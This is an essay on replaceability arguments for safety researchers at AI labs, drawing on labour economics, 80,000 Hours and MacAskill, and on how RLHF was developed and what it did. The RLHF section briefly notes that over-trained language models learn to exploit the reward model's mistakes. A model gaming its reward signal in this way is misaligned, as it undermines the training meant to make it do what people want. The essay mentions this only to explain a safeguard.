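# Replaceability arguments for discounting the acceleration caused by safety researchers at AI labs

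## What the argument claims

Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI systems, employ researchers to keep those systems from doing harm. Many people who want these jobs fear what the labs are building and worry that joining would help build it sooner. The replaceability argument is that whatever a safety researcher adds to the pace of AI development counts for little, because somebody else would have added it anyway.

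Suppose a researcher thinks that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that the world needs more time to prepare. A frontier lab offers her a job training language models not to deceive their users. If the work succeeds, the people who oversee these models will find it easier to trust what the models report. The lab will also have a better product, since customers pay for answers they can rely on. Her work would then add to both safety and capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do.

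### How safety work speeds up AI

Acceleration here means how much sooner more capable AI arrives because of an action. For one person's work, it makes sense to measure this in days or weeks. Spillover is the part of safety work that also makes AI systems more capable or more profitable, and it can affect the pace of development in several ways.

Safety researchers speed up AI development most obviously through the techniques they develop. A system is worth more when it does what people want, so a method that makes models follow instructions improves the product as well as its safety. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review from the non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. RLHF has helped developers control their models, and it has arguably sped up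 the whole field. The post *When is AI safety research harmful* adds that companies are more likely to deploy a more capable system, and that if safety is very hard, a system its makers believe to be safe probably isn't.

A lab can also assign a safety researcher to other work. She knows how to train and debug large models, and a product team may want those skills before a launch. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, passed on a second-hand report that Google's managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours preparing Gemini, the company's main model, for release. He said he could not confirm the report, so we can use it as an example of such reassignment but not to judge how often it happens.

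Recruitment accelerates capabilities more slowly. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, eleven unnamed experts answered whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities. Expert 3 describes teams that promise to keep their work secret later but meanwhile publish enough to lead others to their capabilities insights, perhaps arguing that they could not otherwise hire the best people. A safety team's papers can also attract engineers to the lab, some of whom will end up working on capabilities.

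Safety researchers can also speed up AI by improving a lab's reputation. 80,000 Hours lists attracting investors, promoting products and generally making the company more successful among the indirect ways staff hasten AI. Someone well known for worrying about AI who takes a safety job does a little of each, even if she never works on a product, because customers and officials take her presence as a sign that the lab is careful. Ellen adds that research into dangerous capabilities may give colleagues ideas for building them.

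These routes probably differ a good deal in strength. 80,000 Hours has the impression that training larger models on more data contributes most to acceleration, and that fine-tuning and other work on already trained models contributes less. But such work still helps make good products, which attract investment that funds faster progress on the fundamentals. Training a model not to deceive is mostly work on an already trained model, so our researcher's acceleration would be largely indirect. 80,000 Hours also thinks that roles aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk accelerate AI less than most jobs at these companies, and that some might even slow it.

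### Counterfactual impact and replaceability

Whether this should trouble the researcher depends on what would happen if she turned the job down. A person's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if they act and what would have happened otherwise. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, explains the idea with an example from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. A surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations and appears to save 100 lives. But if she had not become a surgeon, someone else would probably have held the post and saved many of the same patients. Her counterfactual impact is the number of patients who would have died without her, which is smaller than 100 and perhaps much smaller.

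The same page defines a person's replaceability as the degree to which the impact of the role would vary if the next most likely candidate held it. Read literally, that wording gives the highest score to the person who is hardest to replace. It is clearer to turn it round: replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have produced the same effect had the person not acted. Call it *r*, a fraction between 0 and 1. If a researcher's work at the lab brings more capable AI forward by *A* days, and *r* is the share of those days that would have come about without her, then

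counterfactual acceleration = (1 − *r*) × *A*.

With invented figures, work that accounts for five days and a replaceability of 0.8 leaves one day to her account.

The discount applies to the benefits of the researcher's work as well as the harms, just as it applies to a benefit in Todd's example. Suppose her substitute, the person who would otherwise do the job, would contribute 80 per cent as much as she would to both the lab's products and safety. The harm and the benefit then shrink by the same proportion, so a job that was harmful before the discount is still harmful after it, only less so. The argument can turn a bad job into a good one only if the substitute matches her more closely on capabilities than on safety. That is plausible if the next candidate is an able engineer with little interest in catastrophic risk, but much less plausible if the next candidate is another worried safety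 researcher.

### Replacing a worker and replacing a discovery

So far *r* has stood for one thing, but people who use the argument tend to conflate two claims that require different evidence.

One claim, about labs' hiring, is that so many people apply to AI companies that even somewhat harmful work makes no real difference, since another applicant would have done it, as 80,000 Hours reports the argument. The tools for testing this claim come from labour economics, which the philosopher William MacAskill applied to replaceability in careers.

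The other claim is that the idea is replaceable. Expert 6 observes that some capabilities work has less counterfactual impact because it closely resembles what others are doing anyway. This claim depends on whether other teams, at other labs or in universities, are close to the same result, rather than on the number of applicants.

Even if another team would have made the same discovery later, making it sooner has an effect. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, made this point in the discussion under his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). A commenter had argued that if others would have developed the method anyway, his work on it must have been neutral in its effect. Christiano answered that "Doing things sooner matters a lot", and that this is the main kind of effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher's results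 still have value if someone else would have found them later, and her work still causes some acceleration.

Suppose a safety researcher publishes a technique in March that another team would have published in September. The field gets the technique six months early, but that doesn't mean advanced AI arrives six months early. Much of the six months may carry through to the final date if the technique removes a major obstacle, but almost none will if it is only a minor improvement to customer-service software.

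The two claims can come apart in either direction. Expert 11 imagines an employee with a stroke of genius that would allow artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities, to arrive six months sooner than it otherwise would. Dozens of applicants could have filled her chair, and none of them would have had the idea. The lab can replace the worker easily and the discovery hardly at all, and a count of applicants would give entirely the wrong answer. (Expert 11 notes that she would still have some choice about whether to tell her employer.)

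Now suppose that the lab cannot find anyone else for the safety role. 80,000 Hours says such roles can be very hard to fill because they require great skill, a close understanding of the risks, and sometimes years of experience. Without her, the lab would lack her engineering help and her reputation, but a rival lab would publish the same honesty technique two months later than she would have. So her full contribution to the lab's daily work is counterfactual, while her technique gives the field only a two-month head start.

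The routes therefore need separate treatment. Whether the acceleration would happen anyway depends mainly on other research teams in the case of spillover through technique, on whether the lab can find someone else to do the work in the case of engineering help, and on whether the substitute has a reputation the lab can benefit from in the case of reputation. It also depends on the kind of research. According to *When is AI safety research harmful*, highly theoretical safety work might well not happen without the person who does it, whereas empirical work has a smaller counterfactual impact. This partly supports the replaceability argument, since most of the spillover probably comes from experiments on current models. But it also lowers the counterfactual value of the safety results from those experiments.

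### Other reasons for giving acceleration little weight

A researcher might also not worry much about acceleration for three other reasons that are easy to confuse with the replaceability argument. None of them depends on whether anyone could replace her.

Some people hold that the benefits of the work outweigh the acceleration. Expert 10 thinks that speeding up capabilities is bad, all else equal, but that one engineer or researcher usually speeds them up only slightly, and that better safety research, influence within the lab and career development can easily outweigh this. Expert 8 reasons that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person enlarges the field by one part in 6,000. Unlike the replaceability argument, this estimate assumes that the newcomer displaces nobody. It also treats researchers as interchangeable, whereas Expert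 9 maintains that the best people in AI account for large amounts of progress on their own. Expert 3 disagrees about capabilities work, arguing that the harm of hastening AGI before anyone knows how to direct it far outweighs the side benefits.

Others doubt that faster progress is bad, usually because of what researchers call a hardware overhang. If AI research slows while the world's stock of computing power keeps growing, developers may later make a sudden jump, and society will have less time with systems that resemble dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. A careful lab that moves quickly might also keep reckless competitors from entering the field. Expert 4 sees effects of comparable size in both directions and advises against confidence in any answer. In its 2023 text, 80,000 Hours took these points seriously but judged that the loss of preparation time probably matters more. Anyone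 who thinks acceleration is good has no harm to discount, and high replaceability would only reduce the researcher's credit for it.

The remaining position leaves acceleration out because nobody can predict its long-run effects. It draws on a philosophical literature about "cluelessness". Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* separates simple cases, in which there is no more reason to expect an act's unforeseen effects to be good than bad, from complex ones, in which there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For complex cases, *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting aside, or "bracketing", the effects we are clueless about and deciding on the rest. In its example, a donor can pay for malaria nets, which give one child a benefit of 10, or grant a sick child's wish, worth 1. Either way, future generations gain 50 unless resources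 run out, in which case they lose 100. The probability of that loss is 0.3 if the donor grants the wish, but anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor buys nets, because saving lives may affect population growth. The expected total is then 6 for the wish and somewhere between −60 and 15 for the nets, so neither option is clearly better. If future generations are bracketed out, the nets are better, by 10 to 1. The paper gives two versions of the rule. "Bottom-up" bracketing drops every individual for whom the better option is unclear, while "top-down" bracketing bases the decision on the largest groups for which it is clear. The paper favours top-down bracketing, because the bottom-up version can recommend an option that is worse overall however things turn out. Both versions can produce circular rankings (A over B, B over C, C over A), an objection the paper answers with a modified rule for sequences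 of choices.

A researcher who reasons in this way could grant that her work would bring advanced AI forward by five days, and that nobody would have done the same work in her place, but still ignore those days because she cannot tell whether they make the far future better or worse. However, Kollin and colleagues argue that we are also clueless about the long-run value of trying to prevent catastrophes, since such attempts can backfire. Bracketing would therefore also exclude much of what drew her to safety research, and she would have to choose based on nearer and clearer effects. If she expects a catastrophe soon enough to harm people now alive, she needs a separate reason to think she is clueless about the effects on them.

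### What the argument depends on

80,000 Hours thinks that the replaceability argument "isn't that strong", and its objections suggest what a defender would have to establish. A job offer from a lab is some evidence that the recipient would do the job better than the next candidate, so a defender needs to show how close that candidate would come, on both capabilities and safety. High salaries and rapid hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent, so the lab may have room for both people. The defender therefore also needs to show whether the new hire would displace another researcher and, if so, where that researcher would go. For discoveries, the defender needs to estimate how long the field would have waited for another team to make them, and how much that wait would have delayed more capable AI.

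80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. This is a problem for both sides, but more so for defenders of the argument, because a researcher who cannot estimate *r* has no grounds for setting it close to 1.

Even if she could estimate it, a defender would still have to explain why the existence of a substitute should lessen her responsibility. According to 80,000 Hours, a person who believes that the work is harmful has a strong common-sense moral reason not to do it herself, even if it would go ahead without her. There is also a problem if the able candidates who could replace her are relying on the same argument. Each of them is then treating the others' willingness to take the job as fixed, when it is partly a result of the argument itself.

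## Someone else would take the job

MacAskill gives the most careful statement of the hiring version of the argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (online 2013, print 2014). He was defending what effective altruists call earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The paper doesn't discuss AI, and the argument needs several further premises before it applies to a safety researcher at a frontier lab.

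### MacAskill's accounting

In MacAskill's main example, a graduate named Sophie could work for a charity as a doctor in the developing world, earning $50,000 a year. Or she could take a job that pays $150,000 on average, give away two thirds of it, and live on the same amount. Suppose she would save ten lives a week as a doctor. Many people apply for such jobs, so if she turned this one down, the charity would hire someone else, who would probably be slightly worse at it and might save nine. By taking the job, Sophie would then save one extra life a week.

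If she turned down the lucrative job, someone else would take it, but that person would probably donate very little, so nearly all the good her donations do depends on her.

The figures of ten and nine only illustrate the method. For a realistic case, MacAskill guesses that half the good a graduate would do in a charity job would happen anyway, and that her donations could pay for two charity workers at organisations ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. Giving then does 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 times as much good as working for the charity, and replacement accounts for only the last factor of two. In a footnote, he accepts that replacement can be considerably more complex. He leaves the complications out because they don't affect his philosophical point, though they do affect the size of the discount.

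MacAskill then considers jobs that do harm. Suppose Sophie's highest-paying offer comes from a petrochemical company, whose emissions speed up climate change. If she refuses, the company will hire another engineer and emit just as much. She has no reason to think she would cause more emissions than that engineer, and since she cares about the people climate change hurts, she might even find ways to reduce them. So nobody is worse off if she accepts, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill thinks it would be perverse to say that a harmless job with much lower pay is the better choice.

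He rules out careers such as contract killing. If a person would do more harm than her substitute, he requires the good her donations do to far outweigh the extra harm. He also defends the conclusion against moral objections, partly by comparing Sophie with Oskar Schindler.

### From a petrochemical company to an AI lab

Applied to a frontier lab, the argument would be that if a safety researcher declines a job, the lab will hire the next of several able applicants, who will train the same models with the same equipment and help the same product teams. On this view, her refusal would not delay more capable AI at all, and the world would lose whatever she would have done better than the next applicant.

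The replaceability argument works only if the lab fills the post soon. If a researcher turns down the job and the lab needs eight months to find someone else, the work she would have done in those months is lost, along with any acceleration it would have caused.

The argument also requires that the substitute speed up AI about as much as the safety researcher would. This is fairly plausible for petrochemical engineers, since a company's emissions depend much more on its plant than on which engineer it employs. It is less plausible for research, where a lab that picks the best programmer among its applicants probably gets more engineering from her than it would from its second choice. MacAskill's charity example likewise assumes that an employer with good selection criteria gets slightly more from its first choice than from its second.

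The person who takes the job must provide some benefit that the substitute would not. Sophie's benefit comes from her donations, not her work, so the availability of other engineers doesn't reduce it. A safety researcher usually hopes to do good through the job itself, so the discount reduces her benefit as well as the harm, unless she donates much of her salary as Sophie does or is much better than the substitute at safety specifically.

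MacAskill also doesn't say what happens to the engineer Sophie displaces. That engineer may go to another oil company. Similarly, a researcher who loses a post at one lab may join a rival and cause the acceleration there instead.

Finally, the argument requires the number of jobs to stay the same when one more person wants one. MacAskill assumes this in his examples, but economists would expect employers to hire more workers when the supply of workers grows.

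### The net hiring effect

MacAskill and Benjamin Todd asked Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan what mainstream economics implies about this last premise, and he answered in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014). They wanted to know how many more people, on average, are employed in a type of job when one more person becomes willing to do it. This number is the net hiring effect, and it normally lies between 0 and 1.

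Whether someone else would take the job depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, e_D, is the percentage by which the number of people employers want falls when the wage rises by one per cent. The elasticity of supply, e_S, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to work in the field rises when the wage rises by one per cent. Both are written here as positive numbers.

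Suppose that N people work in a field and one more joins. To find room for everybody, the wage falls by a small fraction, *x*. Employers respond by creating e_D × *x* × N new jobs. Meanwhile e_S × *x* × N people decide that the field no longer pays enough and work elsewhere. The wage stops falling once the new jobs and the departures together make room for the newcomer:

e_D × *x* × N + e_S × *x* × N = 1

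This gives *x* = 1 / (N × (e_D + e_S)). Putting that value into the expression for new jobs gives

net hiring effect = e_D × *x* × N = e_D / (e_D + e_S).

N cancels out, so the size of the field doesn't affect the result. The table shows the calculation for three invented pairs of values in a field of 1,000 people.

| e_D | e_S | Fall in the wage | New jobs (net hiring effect) | People who leave |
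|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.04% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the first row, workers leave the field much more readily than employers create jobs, so the newcomer mostly displaces others. In the last row, employers create jobs more readily than workers leave, so most of her labour is additional. If everyone in the field did equally good work, and those who left it did nothing to speed up AI, the net hiring effect would equal 1 − *r*, where *r* is her replaceability. On those assumptions, if her work brought advanced AI forward by five days, she would be responsible for one of those days in the first case and four in the last.

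Taking the job has no effect on the total number of people working on AI only if demand for labour doesn't respond to wages at all, or if supply is infinitely elastic. A worried researcher may easily mistake her own situation for the second case. As O'Keeffe-O'Donovan points out, a single firm among many identical ones faces an infinitely elastic supply of labour, because its workers can get the same job elsewhere. One lab might therefore be able to replace her at once, at no extra cost, while the number of people working on AI across all labs still rises because she joined. The relevant elasticities are those of the whole field, since the pace of AI development depends on it.

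### Where the effect is large and where it is small

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan argues that no single figure fits every kind of work. Where the number of posts is capped, the net hiring effect is close to zero. Britain trains a nearly fixed number of doctors and barristers each year, so an extra applicant changes who gets a place but not the number of places. A minimum wage or union agreement that keeps pay above the market level has a similar result, because pay cannot fall to make room for the newcomer. An extra applicant to a lab's fellowship programme with twenty places a year would probably also have a net effect close to zero.

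Where skills transfer easily, as in banking and consultancy, he expects less than half an extra job, since people can move to similar work if pay falls. In the charity sector he expects between a half and one, because many people who work for charities badly want to do so and few of them leave over a small pay cut. For very specialised posts he thinks supply and demand may be the wrong model. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has said it struggles to find people who meet its criteria, so someone who joins it probably increases its staff by close to one.

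A safety researcher has something in common with each of these groups. She can program, so many other employers would want her, which makes supply more elastic and lowers the net hiring effect. If she cares so much about catastrophic risk that she would stay despite a pay cut, she is more like a charity worker. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan also suspects that demand for labour is fairly inelastic in knowledge-based industries, where employers cannot easily replace people with other inputs. This would also lower the effect. But if few people can do the work, she is closer to the GiveWell employee.

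Replaceability also depends on career stage. Someone who enters a British medical school does not increase the number of doctors in training. Once qualified, she enters a more ordinary labour market, where O'Keeffe-O'Donovan suspects that supply and demand are both fairly inelastic. If they are equally inelastic, each additional doctor adds half a post, and he finds Gregory Lewis's separate estimate of 0.6 very reasonable. Similarly, a safety researcher might almost fully displace another applicant when she applies for a training programme, but hardly displace anyone ten years later.

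Measured elasticities don't help much with any particular job. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites a 1989 study by Sullivan that put the elasticity of nurses' supply to an individual hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later study by Staiger and colleagues that put it at 0.1. If we assume, for illustration, a demand elasticity of 1, the net hiring effect is about 0.21 with Sullivan's highest figure and about 0.91 with Staiger's. Neither study's estimate would describe the whole profession, since a nurse can leave a hospital without leaving nursing. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thinks it implausible that a suitable study will exist for the market a given job seeker is about to enter.

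The model also has limits that matter for AI. It assumes many employers, but only a few companies train the most capable systems. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan says that when employers are few enough to set wages, the net hiring effect is slightly larger, though still between 0 and 1. The model also treats all workers as roughly equal in skill and counts workers rather than their output.

### Why one more person still counts

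One more graduate who becomes interested in AI safety may still affect the number of jobs, even though no lab rewrites its budget because of her and a 0.04 per cent fall in the wage may seem too small for anyone to notice.

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan accepts that firms often don't react to tiny changes. Adjusting costs money, so a firm may put up with having slightly too many or too few staff until the mistake becomes expensive. But it does adjust eventually, and any newcomer might be the one who triggers the adjustment. If a thousand extra workers would change employment, each has on average a thousandth of that effect, even though a single worker usually changes nothing.

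Suppose, for example, that labs revise their hiring plans once for every fifty qualified people who enter the field, and that each revision creates twenty-five posts. The fiftieth entrant triggers all twenty-five posts, and the other forty-nine change nothing. An entrant who doesn't know her place in the sequence has a one in fifty chance of triggering the revision, so her expected effect is 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5 posts, the same as if the labs adjusted smoothly. She will probably have no effect, but someone who cares about expected harm should also count the small chance of a large one.

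### Threshold hiring

Some employers hire everyone who meets a standard instead of filling a fixed number of posts. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan took this idea, called threshold hiring, from the writer Ben Kuhn. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn uses the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that he says was expanding as fast as it could find people able to do the work. Such a firm doesn't turn anyone else away when it hires you, so if you decline, it has one fewer employee. In the formula, demand is infinitely elastic and the net hiring effect is 1.

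This may look irrational, because a firm that short of staff ought to spend more on recruiting. Kuhn answers that people with technical skills were so scarce that higher pay might not have attracted more of them, and that profitable firms can survive a lot of irrationality. He adds that we should base our decisions on what firms actually do, whether or not it is rational. He concludes that in most practical circumstances replaceability "fails to hold or is impossible to assess".

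In the comments on Kuhn's post, Paul Christiano agreed that many people in effective altruism made their analysis worse by invoking replaceability. But even if there were only one employer, and it hired strictly by a standard, he would expect each new hire to affect where it set that standard in future. Accounting for this would bring the net effect much closer to the ordinary supply and demand answer.

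Suppose a lab hires everyone who scores at least 80 on its tests. A safety researcher who scores 90 joins and takes on the most valuable problem that nobody was working on, so the next hire has to work on something less valuable. After enough such hires, the lab decides that people who score 80 are no longer worth their salaries and raises the bar to 81. It then rejects an applicant with 80.5 whom it would have hired if fewer people had joined, and no recruiter would connect that rejection with the safety researcher.

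Christiano argued that this is how the standard model often looks from inside a firm. Each new trader may leave slightly less profit for others in the sector, but no single firm is large enough to notice that its own hires are worth less. Each firm sees only a hiring standard, which rises slowly as people enter the sector and falls as they leave. A lab manager could truthfully say, "We would have hired you both". The net hiring effect could still be well below 1, because the person displaced would have worked at another lab two years later.

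This answers the claim that the net hiring effect must be 1 under threshold hiring, but it doesn't show that the effect is small. Slow adjustment also matters more here than in finance. If standards take several years to adjust, and our researcher worries about what labs will build in the next two years, most of her labour will be additional during the period she cares about.

Kuhn had also objected that firms' hiring is too opaque to trace the counterfactual. Christiano granted that this should make us trust the obvious model less, but he did not see why it should make us believe that each person who takes a job adds one to the number of people doing it. He would keep the supply and demand answer as the default unless someone had clear evidence against it.

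In the same discussion, Todd estimated that one more person in an ordinary job market would create between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. These figures are the first and last rows of the table above, where the elasticities differ by a factor of four in opposite directions. The range is his judgement, not a measurement. He added a separate discount for diminishing returns, since the thousandth doctor achieves less than the tenth. Even so, he did not think the reduction made a person's direct contribution negligible.

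Todd later described AI safety as a case of threshold hiring. In the interview *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), he said that organisations such as DeepMind and OpenAI had plenty of money, and that anyone above a certain standard could usually get a job. He thought money alone could not quickly produce more such people, because good safety research requires someone who really cares about the problem. If he was right, someone who joined a safety team in 2020 displaced few others in the short run.

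### Chains of replacement

If the safety researcher does displace someone, that person will probably find another job. In his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) makes this his main objection to what he calls the Simple Analysis, which compares a worker with her substitute. The substitute takes a second job that somebody else would have held, and that person moves on to a third. Todd calls this the Iteration Effect, and he replaces the Simple Analysis with a Sophisticated Analysis that counts the consequences of every step.

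The chain can change the answer a lot. Suppose researchers B, C and D hold similar posts at three different labs. B's work brings advanced AI forward by four days, C's by three and D's by two, for a total of nine days. Then researcher A, whose work would add five days, takes B's post. B moves to C's post, C moves to D's, and D leaves AI. The total is now 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 days.

On the Simple Analysis, A has added one day, because she adds five where B would have added four. When we count the whole chain she has added three days:

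(5 − 4) + (4 − 3) + (3 − 2) = 5 − 2 = 3.

The middle terms cancel, leaving the difference between A and the person who finally drops out. The number of posts hasn't changed, so the net effect on hiring is zero, but A's work still adds more than half of what it appears to add. If the person who drops out is much less able than A's immediate replacement, comparing A only with that replacement makes her look far more replaceable than she is.

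The chain also increases her net effect on safety, if D was the weakest of the four at safety work too. It therefore undermines both the excuse that she causes almost no acceleration and the worry that she achieves almost nothing for safety.

Real chains are less tidy. B might leave the labs for a non-profit that does safety research and builds no products, and then A's arrival would cause less acceleration and more safety research than the example suggests. B might instead join a capabilities team at a rival lab. D might not leave AI at all. There is also a second chain, because A would have done something else if she had refused the job, and might have displaced somebody there. *The replaceability effect*, an early 80,000 Hours post, mentions both chains in a discussion of investment banking and concludes that all these effects are pretty small in such a competitive industry. That may be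 true of each step, since neighbouring candidates in a competitive field are often similar. It is less safe to say this of the whole chain, because small differences in the same direction add up.

If the researcher takes a job from someone who shares her concerns, that person does useful work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* suggests that it can be worth taking a job in which you are no better than your substitute, because this frees the substitute for something else. In the 2020 interview, Todd pointed out that this balances the discount for replacement. If nobody else would have done the job, all of the researcher's work is additional, and if someone equally able would certainly have done it, that person is now available to do good elsewhere. Arden Koehler, his interviewer, objected that there may not be enough good jobs. If the field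 has only a hundred worthwhile openings and the researcher takes the last one, the person she displaces has nowhere useful to go. Todd agreed that she would then be more replaceable, though he noted that the other person could at least earn money and donate some of it.

How much a safety researcher accelerates AI by taking a post depends partly on where the displaced applicant uses their engineering skill instead. An applicant who took a capabilities job would speed up AI, and the researcher would be part of the cause, whereas one who joined a government department would not. The researcher can't work out which is more likely from the number of people who applied for the post.

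### How 80,000 Hours changed its view

Much of the argument's popularity comes from early posts by 80,000 Hours, which presented it more simply than the work described above. One of them, *Just what is making a difference*, argues that careers with a reputation for being ethical are extremely competitive, so the person who would otherwise get the job is likely to be almost as good at it. It concludes that most people would make "almost zero" difference by taking such a career. The organisation now marks the post as out of date. The step from "competitive" to "almost as good" is doubtful. In the 2020 interview, Todd argued that if ability is very unevenly distributed, the gap between the best candidates can be wide even when hundreds of people apply.

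*The replaceability effect* is more cautious. It argues that if a banker declined a job, somebody else would take it, and that she might behave better in it than her replacement would. But it concludes only that the harm is somewhat less than it first appears, and adds that there is obviously still a harm.

In 2015, 80,000 Hours withdrew the stronger version of the argument. Todd's *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* describes two common misuses, in which people ignored either the harm or the good a job would do because someone else would do it anyway. Todd says the argument shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, and that nobody knows how much smaller. If it is half as large, a job that looks very harmful can still do a lot of harm.

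He gives three reasons why the discount is hard to estimate. The employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary. The person who got the offer was the top candidate and may be much better than the next. And the next candidate, if not hired, can work somewhere else, with complicated indirect effects. All three reasons apply to a lab's safety team, and if the top candidate is also the best engineer, the gap between the two candidates increases the harm as well as the good.

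Todd admitted that 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that direct impact is typically near zero, and that it had used replaceability as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. He had conceded less under Kuhn's post, where he said that the organisation had never claimed that a person's net direct impact in a harmful career is zero. He apologised because he feared that the simple version of the argument had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. He still defended the argument's main purpose, which was to show that a person's true impact differs from the good they do directly, and its use as a case for earning to give, since donations are harder to replace than direct work.

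MacAskill's public advice moved in the same direction. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (MacAskill 2017) advises against work that does serious direct harm, with few exceptions, even if the work seems likely to do more good than harm overall. By 2020, Todd roughly estimated that replaceability might halve a person's impact. He considered this a minor correction because people are usually far more uncertain about how much good an organisation does and how well they would fit there.

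For those who still want to estimate the discount, the 2015 post recommends researching the particular job, such as by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. A safety researcher could ask a lab this before accepting an offer. She would learn whether the job would stay unfilled and perhaps how good the next candidate is, but the lab is unlikely to know where that candidate would go instead.

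## Someone else would make the discovery

Even if a lab could not have replaced a researcher, her discoveries may have done little to speed up AI, because another team may have been about to make them. The usual example in this debate is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Safety researchers developed the method, chatbots came to depend on it, and Christiano has publicly debated how much it sped up AI.

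### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word on web pages, which isn't the same as learning to do what a user asks. RLHF uses people's judgements to make the model better at doing what users ask. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

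Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. This step, supervised fine-tuning, involved no reinforcement learning and used only about 13,000 prompts.

The researchers then had models produce between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and contractors ranked them. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give each answer a score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

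1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the rankings as well as possible.

In the last step, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. With too much of this training, a language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that had learned by imitation:

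adjusted reward = score − β × log(p_new / p_old).

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the model in training and the imitating model assign to the answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3β.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT's training is one of the clearest examples of spillover, because it made the model both more truthful and much more useful to customers.

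### How safety researchers developed it

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to take the ones they rate highly. He expected this to cause problems with very capable systems, because people can't always tell whether an action is good, and he wanted to work on remedies in which AI systems help people judge actions. But most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought human evaluations cost too much to train AI on at all, so they took no interest in the later problems.

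*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that training programs on human feedback took a manageable amount of human effort. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by showing people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which they preferred. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the programs did, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

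In 2017, Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings, and wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Those papers had dealt with much simpler problems. Christiano's team added scale and the engineering needed to make the approach work with modern neural networks.

Christiano meant to have a version for language models by mid-2018, but it took about two and a half times as long as he had planned. An early prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then joined OpenAI and built a larger team. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported the results. The team used 5,000 human comparisons to train a version of GPT-2 to continue a text in a chosen style, and people preferred its continuations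 to those of the model before this training 86 per cent of the time. Summaries went less well, as models trained on 60,000 human labels mostly copied whole sentences from the original text.

A follow-up project improved the summaries until the method seemed ready to use in products, and Ryan Lowe came to lead the work of applying it. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, more than a year before the InstructGPT paper and almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

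### Christiano's defence

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano defended his work on RLHF against the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous capabilities. He thought the work was worth doing because researchers can study harder safety problems much better once they have built the basic solution.

He discounted the acceleration partly because, he argued, RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' revenue. Imitation worked nearly as well, and cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but also to become "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it", meaning that it would have several sufficient causes and would still happen if one were removed.

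On this view, the more harm a technique does by accelerating AI, the larger the discount. When a technique is worth little, nobody else works on it, but it hardly speeds anything up. Once it is worth a lot, many teams have a reason to develop it, so the person who got there first is responsible for little of the acceleration. The argument is weakest when a technique has become valuable but rivals haven't noticed yet. If they take two years to notice, the safety researchers who already have it working give the field a two-year head start.

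Christiano also argued that safety researchers are a small share of the people working on AI, that they aren't trying to speed it up, and that each additional person working on the same thing at the same time adds less, so we should expect their accidental contributions to be a small part of total progress. He allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn this presumption. RLHF is an obvious candidate. It made a small model more popular than one a hundred times its size, and we can learn little about its effect from an average across all safety research.

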